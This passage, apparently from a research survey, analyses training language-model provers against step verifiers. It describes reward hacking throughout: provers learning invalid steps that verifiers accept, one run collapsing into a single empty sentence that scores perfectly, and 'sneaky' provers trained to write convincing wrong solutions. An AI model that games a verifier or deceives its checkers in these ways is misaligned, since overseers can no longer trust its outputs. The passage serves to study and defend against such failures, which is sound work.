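| Copying from the source | Tree roots reduce soil erosion | The proof makes no progress |
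| Adding an empty phrase | As the premises show, planting trees increases soil erosion | A false conclusion may pass |

Dropped details should be easier to catch in a proof than in a summary. A summary can leave out the reason for an arrest and still be good, and Roit and colleagues' raters preferred the shorter versions. A proof usually has a fixed goal, such as "Planting trees prevents soil from washing away". If an early step concludes only that planting trees may affect erosion, a later step has to get from there to the goal, and that step is invalid. The weak conclusion helps the prover only if the verifier also accepts the invalid step.

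Unsupported additions are more harmful in a proof than in a summary. The summarizer can't alter the article, so an invented job title affects only the summary it appears in. A prover's accepted conclusions become premises for later steps, so one unsupported addition can affect every step that uses it.

A step verifier based on RoBERTa would also be weaker relative to the model it checks, because the prover would be far larger and contain much more knowledge. Roit and colleagues' classifier was at least as large as every summarizer they trained against it, and it still missed most of the small additions.

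Finally, ordinary training had taught their summarizer to invent details, and nearly three quarters of its summaries had a problem that it could often fix by deleting a few words. A strong prover, by contrast, starts with mostly valid steps, and its remaining errors tend to be on steps it finds hard. Deleting a few words won't usually fix those, so the prover may find wording that gets past the verifier more easily than it finds a valid inference.

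## Training a stronger prover against a fixed step verifier

A fixed verifier keeps the same errors throughout training, while the prover changes with every update. The argument that the prover will learn to write false accepts has four premises:

1. Some invalid steps get high scores.
2. The prover can find them.
3. They are easier for the prover to write than valid steps that score as well.
4. Nothing else in the reward rules them out.

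A verifier built from an entailment classifier will almost certainly give some invalid steps high scores. About a third of the science steps that Weir and colleagues' best classifier accepted were invalid, even though no prover had been trained against it. How high an invalid step must score for training to favor it depends on the reward. The step only has to pass if the reward is pass or fail, but if the reward is the score itself, the step has to outscore the valid steps that the prover would otherwise write.

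The second premise holds for ordinary mistakes, because the prover already makes them. It is less certain for odd wording, because a prover learns only from what it samples. Suppose a training run samples 16 five-step proofs for each of 1,000 problems, or 80,000 steps. A phrase with a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing in a step would appear about eight times, but one with a 1-in-10-million chance probably wouldn't appear at all. Steps that the verifier overrates may not be that rare, though. In NLProofS, searching on the verifier's score alone gave worse proofs than not searching.

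The third premise varies the most. A capable prover can conclude that planting trees decreases soil erosion as easily as it can write the opposite. On a topic it handles poorly, it may produce a plausible sentence much more easily than a valid inference.

The fourth depends on what else the developers reward. Checking final answers against a key penalizes steps that lead to a wrong answer, but many solutions with invalid steps still reach the right one. In the GRACE test set, Pham and colleagues found that 49.5 percent of the solutions with at least one bad step did so. Requiring a proof to end at a fixed goal has a similar limit, because the verifier may also pass the invalid step that connects a bad conclusion to the goal.

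### When valid steps are rare

Suppose a verifier accepts 95 percent of valid steps and 5 percent of invalid ones. The table shows what the verifier accepts out of 1,000 attempts, depending on how often the prover gets a step right.

| Valid attempts | Valid and accepted | Invalid and accepted | Valid share of accepted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
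| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |

The verifier mostly rewards valid steps when half the attempts are valid, but when only 2 percent are valid, 72 percent of the steps it accepts are invalid.

A common training method makes the hard topics count for more. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for each problem and measures how far each reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. That number, the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages the output. If each output is one step, the reward is pass or fail, and a share $q$ of a large group passes, each accepted step has the advantage

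$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

When half the attempts are valid, $q$ is 0.5 and the advantage is 1. When 2 percent are valid, $q$ is 0.068 and the advantage is 3.7. Fewer steps pass on the harder topic, but the invalid steps that pass get about seven times as much total reinforcement as on the easier topic (49 × 3.7 compared with 25 × 1).

A stronger prover gets more steps right on any given topic, which moves it up the table. But developers tend to train a strong prover on problems that are hard for it, which moves it down. Its mistakes may also be more plausible, and the verifier would then accept more than 5 percent of them.

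### What a KL penalty allows

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{\pi_0(s)\,e^{r(s)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $r(s)$ is the score of step $s$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches 0 only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

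If a valid step scores 0.90 and an invalid one scores 0.99 because of a shortcut, the probability of the invalid step relative to the valid one increases by a factor of $e^{0.09/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Gain of the shortcut step over the valid one |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 2.5 times |
| 0.05 | 6 times |
| 0.02 | 90 times |
| 0.01 | 8,100 times |

If the prover starts out writing one such shortcut step for every 100 valid ones, it ends up writing 90 for every 100 at $\beta = 0.02$. The penalty Roit and colleagues used for their summarizers was equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.11, at which the prover would end up writing a little over 2 for every 100.

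A large $\beta$ also limits good changes. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of a valid step that scores 0.90, relative to that of an invalid step that scores 0.60, increases by a factor of only 4.5.

A pass-or-fail reward removes the shortcut step's advantage. With a threshold of 0.5, both steps get a reward of 1, so both become more likely by the same factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. For the prover that gets 2 percent of its steps right, shrinking $\beta$ drives the probability of rejected steps toward zero while the accepted steps keep their proportions, so the valid share rises from 2 percent to at most 28 percent. This is an improvement, even though most of the steps the verifier accepts are wrong. However, a valid step that scores 0.45 gets no reward, so it becomes less likely relative to every shortcut step that passes.

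The formula describes the result of ideal training. A real run uses a limited number of samples and can drift toward whichever accepted steps it happens to draw most often.

A second reason to prefer a pass-or-fail reward is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven valid steps in a group of eight score 0.90 and one shortcut step scores 0.99, the shortcut step gets an advantage of 2.6, the same as if the valid steps had scored 0. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight steps score the same and the group has no effect on the prover.

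### When the score is the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a prover on mathematics problems with a process reward model's score as its only reward. They first checked how two such models respond to solutions that GPT-4o had edited. Some edits left the reasoning intact and others broke it. The table gives the average change in score.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM (7B) | Skywork PRM (7B) |
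|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering | No | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption to the reasoning | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapping in another question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models ignored changes of style, as they should. They were much less consistent about errors, and the Skywork model barely reacted to false assumptions. The results for swapped questions are unclear because the paper's text describes Skywork as reliably penalizing the swap and Qwen as mostly missing it, but the averages suggest the opposite.

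After training, the prover gained more through style than you would expect from the first row alone. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train the prover, a small language model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard contest for high-school students. They trained it once against a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model and once against the Qwen model.

When the prover was trained against Skywork, its average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. It had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions that received high scores.

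When the prover was trained against the Qwen model, its score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and a solution's score is its lowest step score. A sentence without any mathematics contains no wrong step, so the high score is arguably correct and the reward is at fault. An entailment verifier with the minimum rule could be exploited in the same way, because a "proof" that only repeats a premise would score close to 1. Rewarding only proofs that reach their goal prevents this particular exploit.

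To find out what the prover had learned from Skywork, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained prover's solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Before rewording, the untrained prover's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained prover's averaged 0.641. Rewording lowered the trained prover's average to 0.472, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent.

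The other 57 percent survived rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed. Rewording keeps the length and structure of a solution, and the prover may have learned to exploit those too.

This experiment is weaker evidence about strong provers than it looks, because the prover could solve almost none of the problems. It had few good solutions to learn from, so the third premise held about as strongly as it can. A prover that solved half of the problems would have had a better way to raise its score. The run shows that ordinary training can lead a prover to exploit a reward model's errors without anyone trying to attack the model, but it doesn't show that a prover able to solve the problems would exploit those errors instead.

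The collapse into an empty sentence is more worrying for strong provers. That sentence earned the highest possible score, so even a prover whose correct solutions scored 0.95 could raise its score by writing it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with PURE, a prover that was far more capable at the start also ended up writing nearly empty responses. ScalePRM's prover did improve without an answer key, but its verifier was larger than the prover and explained its verdicts.

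Tiwari and colleagues don't state the strength of any KL penalty, so it is hard to tell whether a stronger one would have prevented either failure.

### Entailment scores alongside an answer key

No published experiment seems to have trained a prover whose only reward is an NLI classifier's judgment of whether each step's conclusion follows from that step's premises. The closest experiments instead compare each sentence of a model's reasoning with a source text, and they also reward correct answers.

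In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) score each sentence 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The reward for a solution is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right. Their method, FSPO, then adjusts the advantage for each sentence, so that training discourages contradicted sentences even in a good solution and encourages entailed sentences even in a bad one.

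This rule would cause two problems in a step verifier. It always reinforces a sentence copied from the evidence, even if the sentence doesn't help. In a solution with an above-average reward, it also reinforces neutral sentences just as much as entailed ones. Li and Ng treat neutral sentences leniently because reasoning is full of harmless phrases like "Wait", but an invented detail that the evidence doesn't mention is also neutral.

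*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to training against an entailment classifier. Its method, FaithRL, uses Vectara's HHEM-2.1 classifier. Vectara trained an early version from a DeBERTa model for NLI, and the current one still takes a premise and a hypothesis. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the open version can run on an ordinary desktop processor.

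FaithRL handles each solution as follows:

1. HHEM-2.1 compares every sentence of the reasoning with the source text.
2. At the first unfaithful sentence, the method cuts the solution off and has the prover continue again from the sentences before it.
3. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1.
4. If the answer is right, each faithful sentence gets 1 and each unfaithful one gets −1, minus penalties for repetition.

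The second step provides two solutions for training that are identical up to the bad sentence and differ from that point on, so any difference in reward comes from the part that differs.

The table compares the methods on five sets of questions about supplied texts. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that another model, Qwen3-32B, judged faithful to the text. The second is the answers' F1 score against the correct answers.

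| Prover | Untrained | Answer reward only | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

The reasoning also improved by the judge's measure. On one set of news questions, the share of the DeepSeek model's sentences that the judge labeled unfaithful fell after training from 21.0 to 7.5 percent when the answer was right, and from 40.6 to 13.9 percent when it was wrong. The judge, Qwen3-32B, played no part in the reward, so these gains can't come entirely from errors peculiar to HHEM-2.1.

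The small classifier was also a better source of reward than a prompted language model. When Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B, faithfulness was lower for all three provers. The largest prover ended at 83.4 percent, below the 90.1 percent it had started with.

But the step scores didn't achieve this alone. Without the second step of the method, the F1 score of the DeepSeek model's answers still rose by more than 9 points, but only 67.2 percent of the answers were faithful, one point better than before any training. The classifier seems to have been most useful for choosing where to cut.

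The prover also exploited the step scores by writing correct sentences that added no information. To discourage this, a penalty lowers the reward for a sentence that closely resembles an earlier one, and the penalty grows with each further sentence that resembles the same earlier one. Removing this penalty lowered faithfulness by 1.9 points, while removing a simpler penalty for repeated strings of words lowered it by 5.7.

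Pham and colleagues tried a similar reward with their own checker, a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned on GRACE's training data. Their reward added the answer's F1 score to the share of steps that the checker classified as faithful. The table shows F1 on logic questions and evidence questions, then the average faithfulness of the steps according to two judges.

| Prover | Reward | Logic F1 | Evidence F1 | Faithful (Qwen judge) | Faithful (Gemma judge) |
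|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None (untrained) | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | None (untrained) | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (untrained) | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
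| | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

The last three rows are the most relevant here because the prover was twice the size of its checker. The step reward still helped, according to both judges. But the gain over answer rewards alone was only 0.4 points on logic questions, which test inference most directly, and 3.3 points on evidence questions.

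The judges aren't fully independent of the checker. The Qwen judge was one of the three models that labeled the checker's training data, and another was a Gemma model. If all of these models miss the same kind of error, the prover could learn to make it, and every score in the last two columns would rise. The answer scores are safer evidence because they compare the prover's answers with known ones.

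In these experiments, a solution could earn a high reward only if its answer was also right, which weakens the fourth premise considerably. A proof step about soil erosion has no answer key, and these results don't show what would happen if the developers trained the prover without one.

### Rewarding matches with reference trees

Another option is to avoid learned scores. *RLET* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) was the first to use reinforcement learning to build entailment trees. Its reward compares each step with the human-written trees in EntailmentBank. A DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters picks two premises to combine, and a separate component writes the conclusion. During training, this component joins the two premises with "and". Only the model that picks the premises learns from the reward.

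The prover's tree may have a different shape from the reference tree, so the method first matches each conclusion to the reference conclusion derived from the most similar set of facts. A step gets a reward of 1 if its premises are exactly those of the matching reference step and −1 otherwise. Its total also includes the rewards of later steps, discounted by a factor of 0.99. If the first of two steps fails to match and the second matches, the first step's total is −1 + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01, so training hardly penalizes it.

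When the prover received only the relevant facts, reinforcement learning raised its F1 score for matching steps from 50.1 to 54.6 and its share of fully correct trees from 33.0 to 34.8 percent.

A prover can't raise this reward with clever wording, because no model judges the wording. But the reward can't teach the prover to write valid conclusions. It also penalizes valid proofs that use premises the annotators didn't choose, and it works only on problems with a reference tree. The reference trees may be more useful as a check on a prover trained with a verifier. Someone should read the proofs if the verifier's score rises while matches with the reference trees fall sharply.

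### Penalties on written reasoning

The rewards in FSPO, FaithRL and GRACE all score the text of the model's reasoning. This could teach a prover to hide a gap in its reasoning instead of filling it. Suppose a prover guesses a conclusion and then writes "I can't derive this, so I'll assume it". An entailment classifier would probably reject that sentence. The prover could raise its score by leaving it out and presenting the guess as a deduction, which would make the proof look better but also make it harder to check.

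It seems safer to let the prover reason freely before writing a separate proof, and to score only the proof. The verifier would no longer score the reasoning directly, but training on the proof could still affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

### What the theory of learned verifiers guarantees

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for step verifiers that learn from their mistakes. In the paper's setting, the verifier receives one problem and one chain of reasoning at a time and predicts where the first faulty step is. An oracle, such as a human expert, then gives the correct location. The chains can be anything, and may depend on the verifier's earlier predictions.

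The main assumption is that a known set of candidate verifiers includes a perfect one. With 1,024 candidates, a verifier that follows the majority of those that have been right so far makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. Some of these mistakes may be false accepts.

A verifier that is allowed no false accepts can make many more mistakes, because it must reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. In the worst case, each wrong rejection eliminates only one candidate, so the verifier can make up to 1,023 mistakes. But in the example Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, allowing one false accept reduces the total to one mistake. They also define a quantity that gives the smallest achievable number of mistakes for any permitted number of false accepts.

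A good verifier can make a weak prover much more reliable. If a prover has a 30 percent chance of writing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct, it will complete a ten-step proof correctly about 6 times in a million. With a perfect verifier checking each step and up to 20 tries per step, the chance rises to about 99 percent, because the probability of failing all 20 tries at any one step is only 0.0008.

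For a learned verifier, Balcan and colleagues prove a similar result that allows for errors. After training, the combined system either returns a proof or answers "I don't know". With high probability over the training data, it returns a wrong proof on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_s$ of problems, where $\varepsilon_s$ depends on how many false accepts the verifier can make while learning. False rejections mostly lead to "I don't know".

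The verifier has to learn from the prover's responses to its own verdicts. If it learns only from records of the prover working with a perfect verifier, it can't learn what the prover does after a wrong rejection, because those records contain none. Balcan and colleagues construct a prover that tends to write a particular invalid step after a wrong rejection, and the verifier can't learn about that step from the records.

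The guarantee doesn't carry over to the plan of training a stronger prover against a fixed entailment classifier, for several reasons:

- **The prover learns.** In the theory, the prover can react to rejections, but its weights stay fixed. The problems also come from the same distribution in training and in use.
- **The verifier doesn't.** The theory relies on an oracle correcting the verifier's mistakes during training.
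- **A perfect verifier may not exist.** Careful annotators often disagree about whether an ordinary science step is valid, so it's unclear what a perfect verifier would be.
- **Validity isn't progress.** The basic theory allows steps that are valid but useless. The result about weak provers needs an oracle that also checks whether each step helps.

The theory fits much better when the verifier only filters the prover's steps and the prover is not trained against it. The prover then could not learn the verifier's errors, though sampling many tries per step could still produce some invalid steps that the verifier accepts. In the ten-step example, suppose the verifier accepts 95 percent of valid steps and 5 percent of invalid ones. About 89 percent of the steps it accepts would be valid, and if its errors were independent, only about 31 percent of the finished proofs would have no invalid step.

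## Retraining the verifier on invalid steps that the prover finds

A verifier doesn't have to stay fixed. Its developers can correct its errors as the prover finds them, usually in a loop:

1. Train the prover against the current verifier.
2. Collect steps that the verifier accepted.
3. Label them valid or invalid, using a source more reliable than the verifier.
4. Retrain the verifier on these steps together with older examples.
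5. Start again with the retrained verifier.

Suppose the prover learns to write "Planting trees increases soil erosion", and the labelers mark the step invalid. The retrained verifier will probably reject that sentence. It may have learned to reject conclusions that reverse the direction of an effect, or only to reject sentences that link trees with increased erosion. In the second case, the prover can make the same mistake about another topic, and the verifier may accept it.

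### People in the prover's place

The first large version of this loop used people instead of a prover. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave online workers a passage and a label and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but fooled the current classifier. The workers saw the classifier's probabilities after every attempt and could try again a limited number of times. When a hypothesis succeeded, two other people checked its label, and a third settled disagreements. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, and it became the next target.

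The classifiers became harder to fool. Confirmed errors made up 18.3 percent of the examples in the first round, 8.1 percent in the second and 8.6 percent in the third, which added new kinds of text. Some of the drop between the first and second rounds came from replacing BERT with RoBERTa.

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the test set from each round. Guessing would score 33 percent.

| Training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
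|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLI data | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 90.6 |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| Plus all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

The test sets exaggerate how little each repair helped with the next round's errors. They contain only examples that fooled the classifier in use at the time, so the 19.3 and the 20.4 are low by design. BERT gives a fairer comparison in round 3, because that round's examples were written to fool a different classifier. With ordinary training, BERT scored 28.8 percent on the round 3 test set. Adding examples from the first two rounds to its training data raised this slightly, to 33.4 percent, and adding examples from round 3 as well raised it much further, to 46.1 percent.

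The kinds of error also changed. Numbers and quantities were involved in 38 percent of the sampled errors in round 1 but only 10 or 17 percent in round 3 (the paper gives both figures). Errors about word meanings rose from 13 to 27 percent. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes writers converging on whatever reasoning is hardest for the current model. On separate tests, the three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 percent but barely changed its accuracy on negation and word overlap.

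Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran the loop for 20 rounds on ten passages. They compared it with two other ways of collecting the same number of hypotheses, one with no classifier to fool and one with a classifier that never changed. NLI researchers wrote the test examples without trying to fool any model.

For the first four rounds, the classifier trained on ordinary examples was the best. By the end, the one trained on examples from the full loop made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, and the fixed-target classifier fell in between. So training with the loop can do more than fix individual errors. But the test used the same ten passages as the training data, and none of the three methods improved accuracy on HANS or on MultiNLI's mismatched set. Even with about 700 training examples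 per passage, the best classifier reached 84.4 percent accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent for people.

### Repairing one known shortcut

A program can write the corrective examples if someone already knows the weakness. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped the subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labeled the second sentence as not entailed by the first, added as many as 1,215 such pairs to about 297,000 ordinary pairs, and trained BERT on the mixture.

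The table gives accuracy on HANS. Every row except the last contains only invalid pairs.

| HANS pairs | Before (%) | With 1,215 added pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 |
| Overlap, with a relative clause | 33 | 83 |
| Overlap, with a passive verb | 1 | 13 |
| All overlap pairs | 28 | 73 |
| Subsequence pairs | 5 | 23 |
| Constituent pairs | 13 | 18 |
| Valid overlap pairs | 96 | 77 |

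Retraining completely fixed the pattern it targeted and carried over well to some related ones, such as relative clauses, but it hardly helped with others. BERT still accepted 99 percent of the pairs in which the premise is an "if" or "unless" sentence and the hypothesis is its main clause. It also rejected many more valid pairs, as it did after product-of-experts debiasing. Accuracy on MultiNLI, the usual test, stayed at 84 percent throughout, so it would not have revealed either the improvement or the additional rejections of valid pairs.

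### Helpful and sneaky provers

In Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game, a large language model writes solutions to grade-school math problems with known answers, and a much smaller model verifies them. Depending on its prompt, the large model plays either a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky prover, which should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took a thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover.

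Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and trains on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct. It learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
2. The prover also starts from its original weights and trains by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

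The reward depends on both the verifier's score and the answer key. If $V'$ is a solution's score minus the average for its batch, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0.\end{cases}$$

A correct solution fits the helpful role, and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. With $V' = 0.8$, a correct solution gives the helpful prover a reward of 0.8 and the sneaky prover a reward of −0.8. Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1, whatever its role, so a solution has to be convincing before its fit to the role affects the reward.

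Kirchner and colleagues also tried a more obvious reward, which equals the verifier's score when a solution fits the prover's role and a flat penalty otherwise. It worked worse, apparently because the two provers quickly developed different styles, which let a verifier separate most correct solutions from wrong ones by recognizing which prover wrote them. A very small classifier could always tell the provers apart under this reward. Under the other reward, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but no better than chance in the last.

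A step verifier could easily learn the same shortcut. If its valid examples came from EntailmentBank and its invalid ones from the latest prover, it could score well by recognizing the prover's style. Both kinds of example should come from the same prover.

### What the game achieved

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them, using three different rewards. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, and larger ones were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth the size of the prover. A verifier a thousandth the size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks for several rounds. These results are good evidence of greater robustness, but they don't rule out exploits that a prover might find with more than 8,000 steps of training.

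The game also helped people check solutions. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as they judged solutions from the untrained prover, which got fewer problems right. Solutions from a prover trained only on correct answers became harder for people to judge. The later sneaky solutions also seemed harder for people to catch, but that result comes from a flawed pilot. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could explain the result.

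When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. The verifier also did not become more robust when it was the same size as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they can't rule out badly chosen training settings.

Another experiment is closer to ordinary training against a verifier. The prover has no assigned role and is trained to maximize the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy falls below 20 percent. Its correct and incorrect solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round. The prover generally took longer to go wrong in later rounds, so this loop does help. However, the resulting verifiers were only sometimes more robust to the sneaky provers, so they had learned to resist one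 way of searching for their errors better than others.

### Keeping the solver's accuracy

The helpful prover grew more accurate over the rounds but never caught up with a prover trained only on correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60 percent and 80 percent, respectively. They try to close this gap by dividing the prover's work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which sees the correct answer, argues for a wrong one.

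| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game, reproduced | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the first three rows are almost guaranteed to come out this way. It is still unclear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no human test, though the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier in the second round. The 22.3 percent may also make the ordinary game look worse than it is. Kim and Lee point out that their version did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may have caused part of the loss.

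The reward has a flaw that matters for soundness. When the solver is wrong, the translator should write a proof that the verifier can easily reject. But in each group of four translations, a translation that scores above average loses at most about 1.7, while one that scores below average loses 2, so the translator still does better by making a wrong answer moderately convincing.

The same division could work for science proofs, with the translator writing the entailment tree. The fixed solver would keep its accuracy, but the translator could still learn to exploit the verifier.

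### Adversarial training for step scorers

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to single steps. Its generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and tries to turn it into a wrong one that the process reward model accepts.

| Result | Generator's payoff | PRM's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, accepted | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong step, rejected | 0 | +1 |
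| Step still correct, accepted | −1 | +1 |
| Step still correct, rejected | −1 | −1 |

Without the −1, the generator could avoid any loss by leaving the step unchanged. Both models have 8 billion parameters, and they take turns training for five updates each. Half of the PRM's training examples are steps from reference solutions, and the other half are wrong steps from the current generator and earlier versions of it. Including steps from the earlier versions keeps the PRM able to detect old errors.

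The generator's mistakes became subtler. On a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it did every calculation correctly but took a plain average of two probabilities instead of a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues tested the PRM by letting it guide four larger models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier PRM, although a simple average of their benchmark scores gives 2.3. They also used the finished PRM as a reward for training a 12-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on one benchmark reached 86.8 percent, compared with 83.0 percent when the earlier PRM provided the reward and 80.0 percent when the reward was for correct answers. These results are encouraging for training a larger prover against a smaller verifier, at least in mathematics.

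The PRM still repeatedly missed one kind of error, in which a solution uses a theorem without checking its conditions, such as by applying a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suggest that their generator had trouble producing such errors. A verifier retrained in this way can keep missing the kinds of errors that its generator rarely produces.

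### Labels for ordinary-language steps

A program, not a person or language model, labels the steps in that system by comparing each altered step with the original. It first checks that the two are similar in length and wording but not identical, then looks for differences in their algebra, numbers, units and so on. Equations that simplify to the same thing count as equivalent, even if they are written differently.

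Ordinary sentences have no such test. "Reforesting hillsides keeps earth in place" is a reasonable rewording of "Planting trees decreases soil erosion", though the two share no words. Changing one word of the original, to give "Planting trees increases soil erosion", reverses its meaning. The same premises can also support many conclusions, and new questions have no reference trees like EntailmentBank's.

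Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, do without reference steps by testing whether a solution can still reach the right answer after a step is altered. Their sneaky generator alters one step in a correct mathematics solution. The model that wrote the solution then completes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if at least 75 percent of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. After two rounds of play, their critic, which judges single steps, had improved from 70.8 to 77.7 percent accuracy on a human-labeled benchmark.

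This method needs an answer key, and it measures whether a step leads to the correct final answer. A valid step that leads to a dead end could count as wrong, while an invalid step that the model later corrects never enters the data. The method would also work badly for multiple-choice science questions, where a model can often pick the right answer regardless of the proof.

For a proof about trees and soil, labels could realistically come from people using a detailed rubric, a stronger language model whose labels people audit, or edits with known effects, such as changing "decreases" to "increases". Edits are easy to make but cover only errors that someone has thought of. A language model can label errors of any kind, but the prover may then drift toward steps that both the language model and the verifier misjudge.

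The labeler has to be very accurate because most accepted steps are valid. If 950 of 1,000 accepted steps are valid and the labeler is right 95 percent of the time on both valid and invalid steps, it marks about 48 of each as invalid, so half of the new "invalid" examples are mislabeled. If a second, equally accurate and independent labeler must agree, only about 2 valid steps are still marked invalid, along with 45 invalid ones.

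Nie and colleagues' data shows the same effect. The checkers failed to confirm 38 percent of the classifier's apparent errors in the first round, and about half in the second and third rounds. As the verifier improves, a growing share of its apparent errors will be errors in the labels.

### Old examples, rounds and stopping

The systems differ in how they mix old and new data and in how often they update.

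| System | Source of labels | Training mix | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Writers and checkers | Everything so far | 3 rounds |
| Wallace and colleagues | At least three people who don't see the writer's label | Everything so far | 20 rounds, about a day each |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Answer key | Equal shares from earlier rounds | Retrained from scratch each round |
| Kim and Lee | Answer key | Each round counts twice as much as the one before | Retrained from scratch each round |
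| Juneja and colleagues | Comparison with a reference step | Half reference steps, half current and past errors | Alternates every five updates |

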